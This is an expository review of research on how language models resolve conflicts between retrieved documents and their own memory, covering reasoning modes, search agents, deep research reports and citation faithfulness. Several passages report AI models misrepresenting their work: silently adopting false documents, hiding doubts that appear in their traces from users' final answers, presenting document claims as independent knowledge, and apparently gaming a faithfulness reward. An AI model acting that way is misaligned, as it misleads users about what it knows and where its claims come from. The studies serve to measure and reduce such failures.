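Much of the disagreement between earlier studies comes from how researchers wrote the false documents. One team swapped a name in a real passage but left other details that fitted the original name, and its models kept their answers from memory 47% of the time. Another team had a language model write a fluent new passage, and models followed it about 96% of the time. The paper attributes the difference to coherence, since the leftover details in a passage with a swapped name are clues that something is wrong.

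Or's test also swapped names. GPT-4o-mini overrode the altered passage in 47.1% of cases and Qwen2.5-72B in 42.5%, compared with 33% to 35% for two smaller Qwen models. All of them had to answer within five tokens, without reasoning. These rates are probably too high, because a model counted as overriding the passage if it gave the original answer an average probability above 5% per token, even if it preferred the name in the passage.

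Instructions matter more than any difference between models. When told to use only the document, the five models in *Three Regimes* followed the false sentence nearly 100% of the time. When told to use their own knowledge, they followed it between 6% and 71% of the time. But instructions don't completely stop a model from using the other source, as Sun and colleagues found with GPT-5.2 on multiple-choice questions. Asked to answer from its own knowledge, it scored 89.2% when the accompanying passage agreed with it, 71.8% when the passage was an implausible contradiction, and 33.7% when the passage was a plausible one. Its memory also affected its answers when it was asked to use only the passage. It then scored about 31 points lower with an implausible contradiction than with a passage that agreed with it.

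Repetition makes a document more persuasive, which matters because search results often copy one another. In Sun and colleagues' tests, repeating a passage was about as persuasive as adding an explanation of why it was right. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, gave four models sets of up to ten documents that all opposed their initial answer to a yes/no question. Paraphrases of one document reversed the answer in 70% to 77% of cases, compared with 63% to 68% for distinct documents.

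Models seem to hold on to memory more when a question takes several steps. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, found that models often fell back on memory alone when a multi-step question required them to combine it with a new premise. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Abundance Conceals Weakness*, tested six models in ten languages with passages that contradicted their correct answers. The models kept the correct answer 28.4% of the time on multi-step questions and 13.4% on simple questions about people, places and works.

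Those two figures compare kinds of question, and the team switched thinking off in the models that had it, so the figures don't show that reasoning strengthens memory. The answer format may also explain part of the gap. The multi-step questions had yes/no answers, so a model that was merely confused by the passage would still give its original answer about half the time. When the answer was a name, a confused model would hardly ever give the right one by chance.

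### Two models with thinking on and off

The closest thing to a direct test is *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, May 2026). It used 200 questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions about subjects of varying fame. Half were about the subjects with the most Wikipedia page views and half about those with the fewest. Each question came with a false but plausible answer, such as the name of another real director for a film.

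There were four prompt conditions. In two of them, one for the famous subjects and one for the obscure ones, the conversation began with the model's own answer, and then a user cited a source that contradicted it. In the third, the model had to answer only from the document. In the fourth, the prompt told the model to use its own knowledge and warned that the document "may contain errors". Each question went through three of the four conditions, which gives about 600 answers per model.

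The study's eight models include Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash twice each, once with thinking on and once with thinking off. The table compares the two modes.

| | Claude, off | Claude, on | Gemini, off | Gemini, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that followed the document (of about 600) | 284 | 262 | 286 | 298 |
| Answers that matched neither source, obscure subjects in conversation (%) | 46 | 48 | 51 | 50 |
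| Answers that followed the document but claimed independent knowledge of it (%) | 4.9 | 4.2 | 5.6 | 4.7 |

With thinking on, Claude followed the document 22 fewer times (a drop of about 4 percentage points as a share of all answers), and Gemini followed it 12 more times (a rise of about 2 points).

The true contrast is a little larger than that, because a third of the answers came from the condition in which the model had to use only the document. Every model complied there 95% to 99% of the time, so thinking could make almost no difference. Without that condition, which contributes about 195 answers to each count, Claude followed the document in roughly 17% of cases with thinking and 22% without, and Gemini in roughly 26% and 23%. The differences still go in opposite directions, and chance could account for much of either, particularly for Claude, whose answers varied from run to run because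 its thinking mode requires random sampling.

A model that follows the document less often doesn't necessarily rely on memory more often, because its answers can match neither source. It may hedge, name both candidates or invent a third. On obscure subjects, about half of the answers from both models matched neither source, whether thinking was on or off.

The comparison also understates the effect reasoning might have. Every prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning before the answer, so the models wrote out their reasoning in the reply even with thinking off. The experiment therefore tests whether hidden thinking adds anything to visible reasoning. An "off" condition in which the model answered immediately would have been a better match for the closed-book comparisons described earlier.

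The last row of the table shows how often models made the opposite error to the one in the lighthouse example, presenting a claim from the document as something they already knew. Llama 4 Maverick did this most often, in 15.2% of the answers that followed the document. Given the false statement that The Hague is in Douglas County, it wrote that there is indeed a village of that name in Nebraska, but no such village exists. The automatic detector raised false alarms about 40% of the time, so the true rates are lower. Thinking reduced the rate by less than a percentage point in both Claude and Gemini, or two or three answers each.

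### Other comparisons of reasoning and its absence

One experiment suggests that reasoning helps models keep their own answers, though the challenge came from another model's argument rather than a document. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, had models try to talk each other out of correct answers to multiple-choice exam questions. Some of the models, including Gemini-2.5-Flash, Qwen3-32B and Hunyuan-7B, can run with thinking on or off. With thinking on, the model under attack gave in less often, by an average of 3.4 percentage points when the attacker sent only its reply and 10.4 points when the attacker also sent its reasoning.

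That gap may have more to do with length than with memory. In a separate test, attackers succeeded 46.3% of the time without their reasoning and 65.8% of the time with it. When random tokens of the same length replaced the reasoning, they still succeeded 61.6% of the time. Length alone evidently makes a message more persuasive, and thinking may protect a model against that. A model can also often work out the answer to an exam question again, which it can't do with a date or a director's name. The experiment used only questions that the model had first answered correctly, so it didn't test whether thinking also makes a model keep its wrong answers.

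Naphade's experiment used 1,635 controversial questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, each with about nine web paragraphs from both sides. Asking for a chain of thought changed the average probability of "yes" by less than half a percentage point. But changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out in the average, which also doesn't show whether an answer moved towards the model's initial view or away from it.

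Some comparisons concern documents that disagree with each other, as is common in web search. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) examined the cases where DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with thinking than without. In 38.4% of them, the version without thinking had failed to compare or reconcile conflicting documents. This suggests that thinking can improve reading, as in the gridworld and chess tests described earlier. The analysis covers only cases where thinking helped, so it can't show how often the model did worse with thinking.

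Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, asked models to estimate a figure, such as a customer retention rate, from four colleagues' conflicting messages. They also switched thinking on and off in four hybrid models, and the effect varied in size and direction across models.

The table shows these results together with a comparison of DeepSeek's two models. That comparison is weaker evidence than the others because the two models differ in training as well as in reasoning.

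| Comparison | What opposed the model's answer | Effect of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, thinking on and off | A false statement from a document | Followed it slightly less |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking on and off | A false statement from a document | Followed it slightly more |
| Hybrid models tested by Zhao, Li and colleagues | Another model's argument | Gave in less, by 3.4 or 10.4 points |
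| Models tested by Naphade, with and without a chain-of-thought prompt | Web paragraphs on both sides | Average change under half a point |
| Four hybrid models tested by Pradhan and Goley | Colleagues who disagreed | Varied by model |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | A false passage | None: both followed it 78% of the time |

Reasoning does not consistently push models towards memory or towards documents. Only the persuasion experiment shows a clear average effect, and its set-up least resembles reading a retrieved page. In the two comparisons that used a contrary document and the same weights, reasoning had effects of a few points in opposite directions. Changing the instruction moved some of the models in *Three Regimes* by more than 90 points. Any general effect of reasoning on conflicts is probably small compared with the effects of the prompt, the plausibility of the document and the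 fame of the subject. But researchers have tested few models this way, and they could have missed an effect that appears only when the "off" condition contains no reasoning at all.

The effect of turning reasoning on also varies between models when information is missing instead of contradictory. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested 13 models with switchable thinking on unanswerable questions, giving them documents from a single search. With thinking on, six Qwen3 models correctly abstained more often, by an average of 11.6 percentage points, while the other seven models abstained less often by the same average amount. The average change across all 13 models is less than one point, which is misleading because the two opposite effects nearly cancel out. The Qwen3 result matches the closed-book tests, where two Qwen3 models also declined more questions with reasoning on.

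When thinking led models to answer instead of abstaining, they didn't always guess at the missing fact. Sometimes they replied that the question rested on a false premise, which is a different kind of claim but may also come from memory. This experiment is closer to the lighthouse case than the conflict studies are, because the documents are missing information. However, it measures whether a model replies, not how many remembered details the reply contains.

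### The same reasoning for opposite answers

Jeripity Venkata's May study also compared the texts a model wrote when it gave one answer in the conversation and the opposite answer when told to use its own knowledge. There were 71 such pairs, all on the obscure subjects. A program removed phrases that credit a source, such as "the document says", and another model converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The study measured how similar two texts were by comparing their lists, where 1 means identical.

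Reasoning that led to opposite answers had an average similarity of 0.784, about 96% of the 0.817 for reasoning that led to the same answer. Texts about unrelated questions scored 0.140.

One question was about Tsutomu Seki's occupation, and the false document called him a politician. With thinking off, Claude described a Japanese astronomer in both replies, one who helped discover Comet Ikeya-Seki in 1965 and also taught guitar. In one reply, it then suggested that another Tsutomu Seki might be a politician and accepted the document's answer. In the other, it rejected that answer as inconsistent with what it knew.

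The 96% figure is less striking than it appears because the measure can't detect whether a single sentence decided the answer. Two paragraphs about the same astronomer will score as similar even if one ends "so he is a politician" and the other "so he is not", since one sentence changes little of the overall meaning. GPT-4o was also a clear exception, with noticeably less similar reasoning for opposite answers. In five pairs that Jeripity Venkata read, its responses cited specific facts in the conversation but reported no specific knowledge when the model was told to rely on its own.

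Hidden thinking may differ more than visible reasoning between responses that reach opposite answers. For the three models with readable thinking, similarity between responses with opposite answers was 0.709 in the thinking and 0.787 in the visible text. Nearly all of that gap came from 13 pairs by Gemini, and there was no gap in Claude's seven pairs.

The content that stayed the same matters more for cited answers. The comet and the guitar lessons came from Claude's memory, and they appeared even when the answer followed the document. Reasoning about a document can therefore bring in remembered facts without changing whether the final answer follows the document or memory. A count of final answers would record the first reply as relying purely on the document, although it contained several claims from memory. If the user had asked for a paragraph about Seki instead of just an occupation,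 those claims would have been natural to include.

### Conflicts that the answer leaves out

A model's trace may include the right fact and note that the document contradicts it, while its answer mentions neither. In an example from *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, R1 was asked where one crosses the Arctic Circle in Norway and given a false passage that put the crossing at Oslo. R1 recalled in its trace that Oslo lies at about 60° north, far south of the circle, and that the real crossing is near the Saltfjellet mountains. It then wrote, "I have to go with what's written there", and answered only "Oslo".

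This trace contains the recall that the second link requires, but the remembered fact does not reach the answer. The trace ended with the document's answer, and the experiments that alter the trace suggest that the conclusion is the part a model is most likely to repeat. Someone who read only the answer would not know about the doubt. R1 followed the prompt, which asked for an answer from the passage, but a sentence about the conflict would have served the reader better.

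In *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) measured in November 2026 how often models disclose conflicts between a document and their memory. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They started with 150 difficult exam questions in psychology, economics and health, and kept the 86 that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time without documents. For each question, a language model then wrote a convincing document supporting a wrong answer. All five models could reason, and the study did not switch reasoning off, so it shows where disclosure occurs but not whether reasoning causes it.

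In the first experiment, the models read a document, wrote a justification of two to four sentences and picked an answer. The team used its own questions and two existing conflict benchmarks. Every prompt contained a conflict, but only about a third of the responses flagged it to the user. The models usually adopted the document's answer on every question set except FaithEval, whose passages are more obviously false. GPT-5.4 flagged conflicts most often, and GPT-5.4 and Claude kept their own answers more often than the other three models.

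Gemini and the two open-weight models mentioned the conflict considerably more often in their reasoning than in the justification shown to the user, while Claude did the reverse. Claude's result is less certain because a summarized trace can omit a passing mention of a conflict. The finding that the open-weight models mentioned conflicts less often in their answers is more reliable, because outsiders can read their traces in full.

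Luo and colleagues distinguish two failures. In silent adoption, the more common one, the model follows the document without mentioning a problem. In flagged adoption, most visible in Gemini and Qwen, the model points out the conflict but follows the document anyway. Models that flagged a conflict in their justification were much more likely to keep their own answer. That doesn't prove that noticing a conflict leads a model to resist, since a model about to reject the document has to explain why.

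Noticing a problem with a source also often has little effect on the answer when sources disagree with each other. In Pradhan and Goley's experiment, one colleague backed a dissenting estimate of 49% with an impossibly narrow margin of error, while the others pointed to about 82%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the margin suspicious in its reasoning, then gave that colleague significant weight and estimated 52% to 55%. When it questioned such a figure in these retention tasks, it still endorsed the source 48% of the time.

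Luo and colleagues' second experiment replaced the multiple-choice questions with everyday requests, such as turning the document into study notes or updating a hospital's emergency protocol. In one case, the document recommends the wrong procedure for a patient with a stab wound to the chest. The user doesn't ask whether the document is right, so the model has to raise the conflict unprompted. GPT-5.4 usually did the task and corrected the error. Claude Sonnet 5 was more likely to refuse when the stakes were high, and flagged errors less often when it did comply.

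Models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. The five models rated plausibility themselves, so their ratings may not match an expert's. The pattern still suggests that models most often fail to disclose a conflict when the reader is least able to spot the error. The figures also include some false alarms, because the models occasionally flagged a conflict in control documents that supported the correct answer.

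The study also rated whether a reader could tell which statements came from the document and which came from the model. All five models made this clearer in their answers than in their reasoning. Across the models, it became less clear as the documents became more formal, from casual posts to research-style papers. A long, formal document gives a model more text to rework, and a detail added from memory is harder to spot among the document's claims than in a rewritten three-sentence post.

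## Memory claims in cited answers from search agents

A search agent is a model that runs its own searches to answer a question and uses what it finds to decide what to search for next. The conflict experiments mostly gave a model one document and asked for a short answer. A search agent may read dozens of pages, write a long trace and finish with several paragraphs of cited text. It therefore has more opportunities to include a fact from memory, and more sources it could wrongly cite for that fact.

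### Where memory can enter the loop

Most search agents repeat a cycle of thinking, searching and reading until they are ready to answer. If an agent gets the question about the Hollin Ness lighthouse, its memory could contribute at five points:

1. Before it searches, the model writes "probably 1887" in its trace.
2. It searches for "Hollin Ness lighthouse 1887", so the guess affects which pages come back.
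3. It reads a page that gives no date, and notes 1887 as if the page had confirmed it.
4. While writing the answer, it adds a date that appeared in neither the pages nor the trace.
5. It puts one citation marker after a sentence that combines the designer's name from the page with the date from memory.

Over a long series of searches, the model rereads its earlier notes. By the tenth search, a date it wrote from memory may look the same as one it took from a retrieved page.

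A guess in the query can also lead to a correct citation if the search finds a page that gives 1887. This is the post-rationalization that Wallat and colleagues describe. They also describe a worse case, in which the model cites a document only because it contains the answer's words. The model could then cite a page about a shipwreck off Hollin Ness in 1887.

### Searches that start from a guess

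*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) measured how much agents rely on such guesses. It used BrowseComp, whose questions describe something through obscure clues and normally take a lot of browsing to answer. Without tools, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the questions correctly at least once in four attempts.

The researchers then let agents search a fixed collection of documents and traced the key information in each query to where it first appeared. For every model, more than half of the queries used information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning. That share overstates the role of memory, since a deduction from retrieved pages also appears first in the reasoning. When a search returned a document supporting the right answer, the four models with reported figures used it within the next three rounds only 25% to 32% of the time.

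In another test, the researchers removed every document that supported the right answer and left the irrelevant and misleading ones. The average score across six models fell to 6.2%, from 26.1% without tools. An agent that answered from memory and ignored its search results should have scored about the same in both cases. The researchers see the drop as evidence of dependence on memory, because the agents did badly once their searches could not confirm their guesses. The result is partly reassuring for cited answers, because the agents dropped most of the correct answers they could give from memory when their searches did not support them. However, some agents may have replaced those answers with wrong ones from the misleading documents.

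*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) supports the same conclusion. On 366 questions, agents that found the key documents answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for those that did not. Correct short answers therefore seldom came from memory alone. But an agent that remembers the answer can search for it by name and be counted as having retrieved the right document, so the comparison cannot separate memory from search skill.

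*LiveBrowseComp* reduces the help models get from memory by using 335 new questions that depend on facts less than 90 days old. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, the 11 models scored 14 to 36 points lower than on BrowseComp, although people solved about 30% of the questions in each set. Part of that gap is probably due to memory helping the models on the older questions.

Some search tools may increase memory's influence over which pages an agent reads. The method in *AgentIR* (2026) sends the search engine the agent's trace along with its query, partly because the trace contains guesses about likely targets. This can find better pages when a guess is right, but it also gives wrong guesses more influence over the search.

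### Whether agents use what they find

Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, checked the connections between the steps of the loop. They tested three open-weight agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and DeSA, which other teams had trained with reinforcement learning to give correct short answers. They asked whether:

- the thinking after a search uses the retrieved text (information-think faithfulness)
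- each search follows from the thinking before it (think-search faithfulness)
- the final answer follows from the last piece of thinking (think-answer faithfulness)

An AI judge scored the first two. For the third, a program checked whether the answer's words appeared in the last piece of thinking. The table gives the percentage that passed on Natural Questions and then on HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from several pages.

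| Agent (7 billion parameters) | Thinking uses retrieved text | Search follows thinking | Answer appears in thinking | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 68.5 / 56.4 | 93.5 / 81.7 | 80.8 / 77.4 | 48.0 / 43.3 |
| ReSearch | 70.7 / 58.6 | 86.9 / 80.8 | 87.7 / 91.2 | 39.6 / 40.6 |
| DeSA | 25.5 / 16.0 | 62.7 / 25.6 | 57.5 / 48.5 | 46.8 / 42.4 |

DeSA answered nearly as many questions correctly as Search-R1, but its thinking made much less use of the retrieved text.

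Thinking fails the check in the first column if it contains unsupported claims or if it ignores the pages, so the column is not a count of memory claims. Zhou and colleagues found that a version of Search-R1 with an extra reward for correct formatting passed only 24% of the time. Its traces often ignored the pages, going straight from one set of results to the next query without discussing them.

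The third check bears more directly on how facts reach the answer. On HotpotQA, about 23% of Search-R1's answers did not appear in the thinking just before them. The model could have taken these answers from a page or from memory while it wrote them. Deleting a sentence from that thinking would not have removed them.

Zhou and colleagues then retrained Search-R1 with a reward for faithfulness as well as for correct answers. For the version that rewarded all but the search step, the total was

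reward = 1.0 × correct answer + 0.05 × thinking uses retrieved text + 0.02 × answer appears in thinking.

The version that rewarded only the first two terms did best. Averaged over seven question sets, the share of thinking that used the retrieved text rose from 60.8% to 69.7%, and correct answers rose from 43.1% to 44.7%. When the faithfulness reward applied from the first training step, the share reached 76.6%, but correct answers reached only 43.3%. The team suspects that the model learned to satisfy the faithfulness reward at the expense of finding answers, so they phased the reward in after the first pass through the data.

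The same small model that gave the faithfulness reward during training also scored the final results, so some of the gain may come from text that this model scores highly but that is no more faithful. The model agreed with a human annotator on 91 of 100 examples, but training can exploit its errors.

None of these short answers had citations. Khan and Bhuyan compared cited answers from three such agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, with those from the chat model the agents came from. They estimated how often each system post-rationalized its citations on four datasets. In 11 of the 12 comparisons, the difference between agent and chat model was too small to distinguish from chance. In the other, R-Search post-rationalized more often than the chat model, by 3.0 percentage points. Some comparisons are uncertain by five points or more in either direction, so small effects remain possible,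 but the results count against the idea that training for correct answers makes citations much worse.

### Agents that start with a false belief

Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate but Not Humble*, moved the study of knowledge conflicts from single prompts to agents. The conflicts most relevant here arose during the work itself. The team chose the tasks as follows:

1. The model answered a question without tools.
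2. The team asked the model whether it stood by that answer.
3. If it did, and the answer was wrong, the question went into the conflict set.

The agent then worked on the question with its usual tools, so search results could contradict its beliefs. The questions came from three sets of difficult search tasks, GAIA, MoNaCo and BrowseComp. Confident false beliefs were common on MoNaCo, whose questions draw on dozens of documents. GPT-5 had one on 261 of the 694 questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had one on 190.

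Agents often answered correctly despite these beliefs. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, got 55.2% of its BrowseComp conflict tasks right. On MoNaCo, an agent running on GPT-5 scored 30.1% on conflict tasks and 50.2% on control tasks, where the model had been right or had held no firm belief. The control tasks use different questions, so a difference in difficulty may explain some of that gap. On BrowseComp, several agents did better on the conflict tasks, perhaps because a model that holds any belief about an obscure subject has some useful knowledge of it.

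The team also measured whether agents noticed a problem during the work and whether they admitted uncertainty in wrong final answers. The most striking case was Claude Code on BrowseComp, which scored 90% for noticing conflicts (an F1 score, which also penalizes false alarms) but admitted uncertainty in none of its wrong final answers. About 52 of the 116 tasks in the conflict set therefore ended in a wrong answer with no warning. As in the studies of undisclosed conflicts, the agent expressed doubt in its trace but not in its answer to the reader.

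Agents admitted uncertainty in far more of their wrong answers when one added instruction asked them to consider other readings of the evidence and name unresolved conflicts. On MoNaCo, the share rose from 1.6% to 60.7% for GPT-5 and from 13.9% to 60.8% for Claude Code. But accuracy fell from 30.1% to 23.2% for GPT-5 and from 8.3% to 3.7% for Claude Code.

These scores come from a GPT-5 judge, which agreed with the majority of three human annotators on only 70% to 72% of a sample. Accuracy also doesn't show how many wrong answers repeated the original false belief, because an agent may have dropped that belief and made a different mistake. Testing the fourth link would require picking out the answers that kept the belief and checking what they cited.

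### Counting claims by source

A more direct approach is to label every claim in an answer by its source. Perez (2026), in *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs*, did this for questions about city neighbourhoods. A program used public map and population data to produce a short brief on the area within walking distance of a point in Chicago, Paris or Hanoi. Models answered three questions about each place, ten times each. Perez prompted them to rely on the brief first and allowed general knowledge for anything it did not cover.

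Perez split each answer into its smallest checkable claims and gave each claim one of four labels. The examples come from a made-up passage about Paris.

| Label | Source of the claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Brief-true | The brief, read correctly | The area has 8,440 residents. |
| Brief-false | The brief, misread | It has over 90 restaurants (the brief gives 79). |
| Recall | Outside the brief, and correct or defensible | It is part of the Marais. |
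| Hallucination | Outside the brief, and false or impossible to verify | Three metro stations are within easy reach. |

Whole-answer scoring would treat the restaurant and metro errors alike, even though the restaurant count is a reading error and the metro claim came from somewhere else.

Five models ran both with and without thinking on the same weights. Thinking changed the share of brief-true claims by at most 2.5 percentage points in either direction, and made answers take 2.6 to 4.6 times as long. If thinking added many more remembered facts, the brief-true share should have fallen noticeably, unless misreadings declined by about as much as outside claims rose.

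Some claims labelled as hallucinations came from the user's question rather than the model's memory. The last question about each place contained a false premise, for example that a Chicago neighbourhood had supermarkets nearby when the brief listed none. Many hallucinations occurred when a model accepted such a premise, including all of those by Llama-3.1-8B in Paris. Anyone using this label to count claims from memory would need to check the question as well as the documents.

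Inference is also hard to tell apart from memory. Perez labelled 2,203 claims by hand and agreed with Claude Fable 5.1, which labelled the full set, on 85% of them. The largest group of disagreements, 88 of 330, involved general remarks such as "convenience stores offer limited fresh produce", which Perez labelled as a fair reading of the brief and the model labelled as outside knowledge.

The models did not search or give citations, but the labels would work for a cited report. There, a claim labeled "recall" that has a citation marker would be the kind of error that the fourth link predicts.

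### Reasoning with web search switched on

Most comparisons of models that use web search measure whether the models' claims are true. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* compares four models on the kind of questions users ask.

| Model | Incorrect claims (%) | Responses with a major incorrect claim (%) | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 thinking | 4.5 | 4.8 | 7.2 |
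| GPT-5 main (no extended reasoning) | 9.6 | 11.6 | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7 | 22.0 | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o (not a reasoning model) | 12.9 | 20.6 | 6.8 |

The reasoning version of GPT-5 made about half as many errors as the non-reasoning version, while o3 and GPT-4o made nearly the same number. In both generations, the reasoning model made more correct claims per response. The extra claims could have come from reading more pages or from memory, and the chart cannot show which.

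Web access probably lowers error rates, at least on questions about people and concepts. The highest hallucination rate for any model and question set is 5.7% in OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* and 37.7% in its *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, although the second chart includes two more models.

The best evidence suggests that reasoning has little effect on how reliable citations are. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) compares reasoning and non-reasoning models that use the same search system. The two versions of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast had citation failure rates within two percentage points of each other on all three of the paper's measures. In a pair of models from Perplexity, an AI search company, the reasoning model's answers matched their cited sources better, and the other two measures barely differed. If reasoning often led models to credit remembered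 facts to their sources, the reasoning models' answers should have matched their sources less well.

*HalluHard* (2026) found that more reasoning effort did not reliably lower hallucination rates, and that DeepSeek's reasoning and chat models behaved about the same. Web search greatly reduced references that failed outright, but models still had trouble making claims that the cited sources supported.

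Reasoning helps agents find evidence. In *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), raising gpt-oss-20b from low to high reasoning effort increased the share of key evidence it retrieved from 17.4% to 49.3%, and its accuracy from 13.4% to 34.6%. Accuracy did not grow faster than the share of evidence retrieved, so there is no sign that the extra reasoning mainly produced answers from memory. However, it may have produced more guesses from memory that led to better queries.

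### Long research reports

Deep research agents are products that run many searches and write a long report with citations. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, checked the visible traces of six of them along with their reports. They chose 100 tasks on which two other agents had made many errors or which had no valid answer. An automatic system split the text into single claims and checked each cited claim in two rounds:

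1. It compared the claim with the documents that the agent cited for it.
2. If those did not support the claim, it searched everything else the agent had retrieved.

A claim is a misattribution if the cited document doesn't support it but another retrieved document does, and a fabrication if no retrieved document supports it. The table gives each as a percentage of all claims.

| Agent | Fabrication | Misattribution |
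|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| OpenAI | 14.6 | 7.5 |
| Perplexity | 9.8 | 12.2 |
| Qwen | 11.5 | 11.4 |
| Grok | 15.1 | 12.6 |
| Salesforce | 10.6 | 21.4 |

As with the unsupported reasoning steps, the fabrication figures are only a rough upper limit on claims from memory. The tasks were unusually hard, so ordinary reports may contain fewer fabrications. The checker was also wrong on 4.8% of claims in one standard test and 12.7% in another, and errors at those rates could account for a large part of a fabrication rate between 10% and 15%.

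In misattribution, unlike in the lighthouse example, the agent retrieved support for the claim but cited the wrong page. With Salesforce's agent, this happened about twice as often as fabrication.

Zhan and colleagues also looked for errors that led to later ones by checking whether an earlier unsupported claim implied a later claim. For Gemini and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that started such chains came in the first third of the run. A mistaken recollection early in a run could spread this way, but the method cannot identify it as a recollection. The team says its method locates errors in the agent's work but does not trace them to what the model has memorized. For the commercial agents, the team also had to rely on whatever trace the provider displayed.

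No published study appears to have followed individual remembered claims from the trace of a long research run to cited sentences in the finished report. Doing so would require a record of each claim's path. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) proposes a graph that links sources to claims through the reasoning between them, along with a simple measure:

coverage = claims with a complete path to their sources / all claims.

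In a graph of where each claim came from, the lighthouse date would lead back only to "I recall" in the trace. Such a graph is hard to build because an agent paraphrases, combines and shortens what it reads, sometimes several times, before it writes a report. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of the field, lists reliable tracking of individual claims over long runs as an open problem.

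### A verdict on each document

One remedy is to make the model write down what each document contributes before it answers. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *From Evidence to Judgment*, trained four open-weight models to write a trace in a fixed format:

1. For every document, the model gives a verdict (supports, partially supports or irrelevant), one key fact and a label for the quality of the source.
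2. It decides how the documents relate, choosing from five types, such as "outdated information" or "no conflict".
3. It writes an answer with citations, or a fixed sentence refusing to answer.

The lighthouse trace should record that page 1 partially supports an answer and that the page's key fact is Merrin's name. The answer would then include a date only if some document's key fact included one.

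A group of language models produced the training examples and attached a quotation to each key fact. Each fact had to follow from its quotation. The quotations stay in the training data and do not appear in the model's trace.

The team tested the models on 736 new questions, with a detailed prompt of 1,965 words and a short one of 40. Refusal F1 combines the share of a model's refusals that were right with the share of necessary refusals that it made. Grounding is the share of claims that a suitable document supports and that the answer cites. Each cell gives the result for the detailed prompt, then the short one.

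| Model | Refusal F1, before | Refusal F1, after | Grounding, before | Grounding, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.43 / 0.03 | 0.91 / 0.88 | 0.62 / 0.03 | 0.84 / 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.37 / 0.02 | 0.91 / 0.91 | 0.85 / 0.11 | 0.81 / 0.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.26 / 0.02 | 0.93 / 0.93 | 0.71 / 0.07 | 0.85 / 0.86 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.35 / 0.00 | 0.83 / 0.84 | 0.62 / 0.08 | 0.80 / 0.79 |

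Training improved refusals substantially and consistently. Before training, the models usually answered even when the documents were insufficient, which is when a model is most likely to fill the gap from memory.

The gains in grounding with the short prompt are less impressive than they look, because that prompt does not describe the citation format and a claim without a citation counts as ungrounded. The untrained models may therefore have lost most of their points for missing citations. With the detailed prompt, the gains were smaller, and Qwen2.5-32B did slightly worse after training.

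The trace itself seems to help. Two of the models were also trained on the same examples without the trace, and these versions scored lower on every measure with the short prompt. But outputs with the trace were about ten times longer.

Mishra and colleagues excluded conflicts between documents and memory from their study, so they did not test whether the method keeps remembered facts out of answers. A model could still add 1887 in the last step, or write it into a key fact as if the page contained it. The fixed format would make the first error easy to catch, because a program could compare each cited claim with the key facts recorded for that document. Catching the second would require checking the key facts against the pages.
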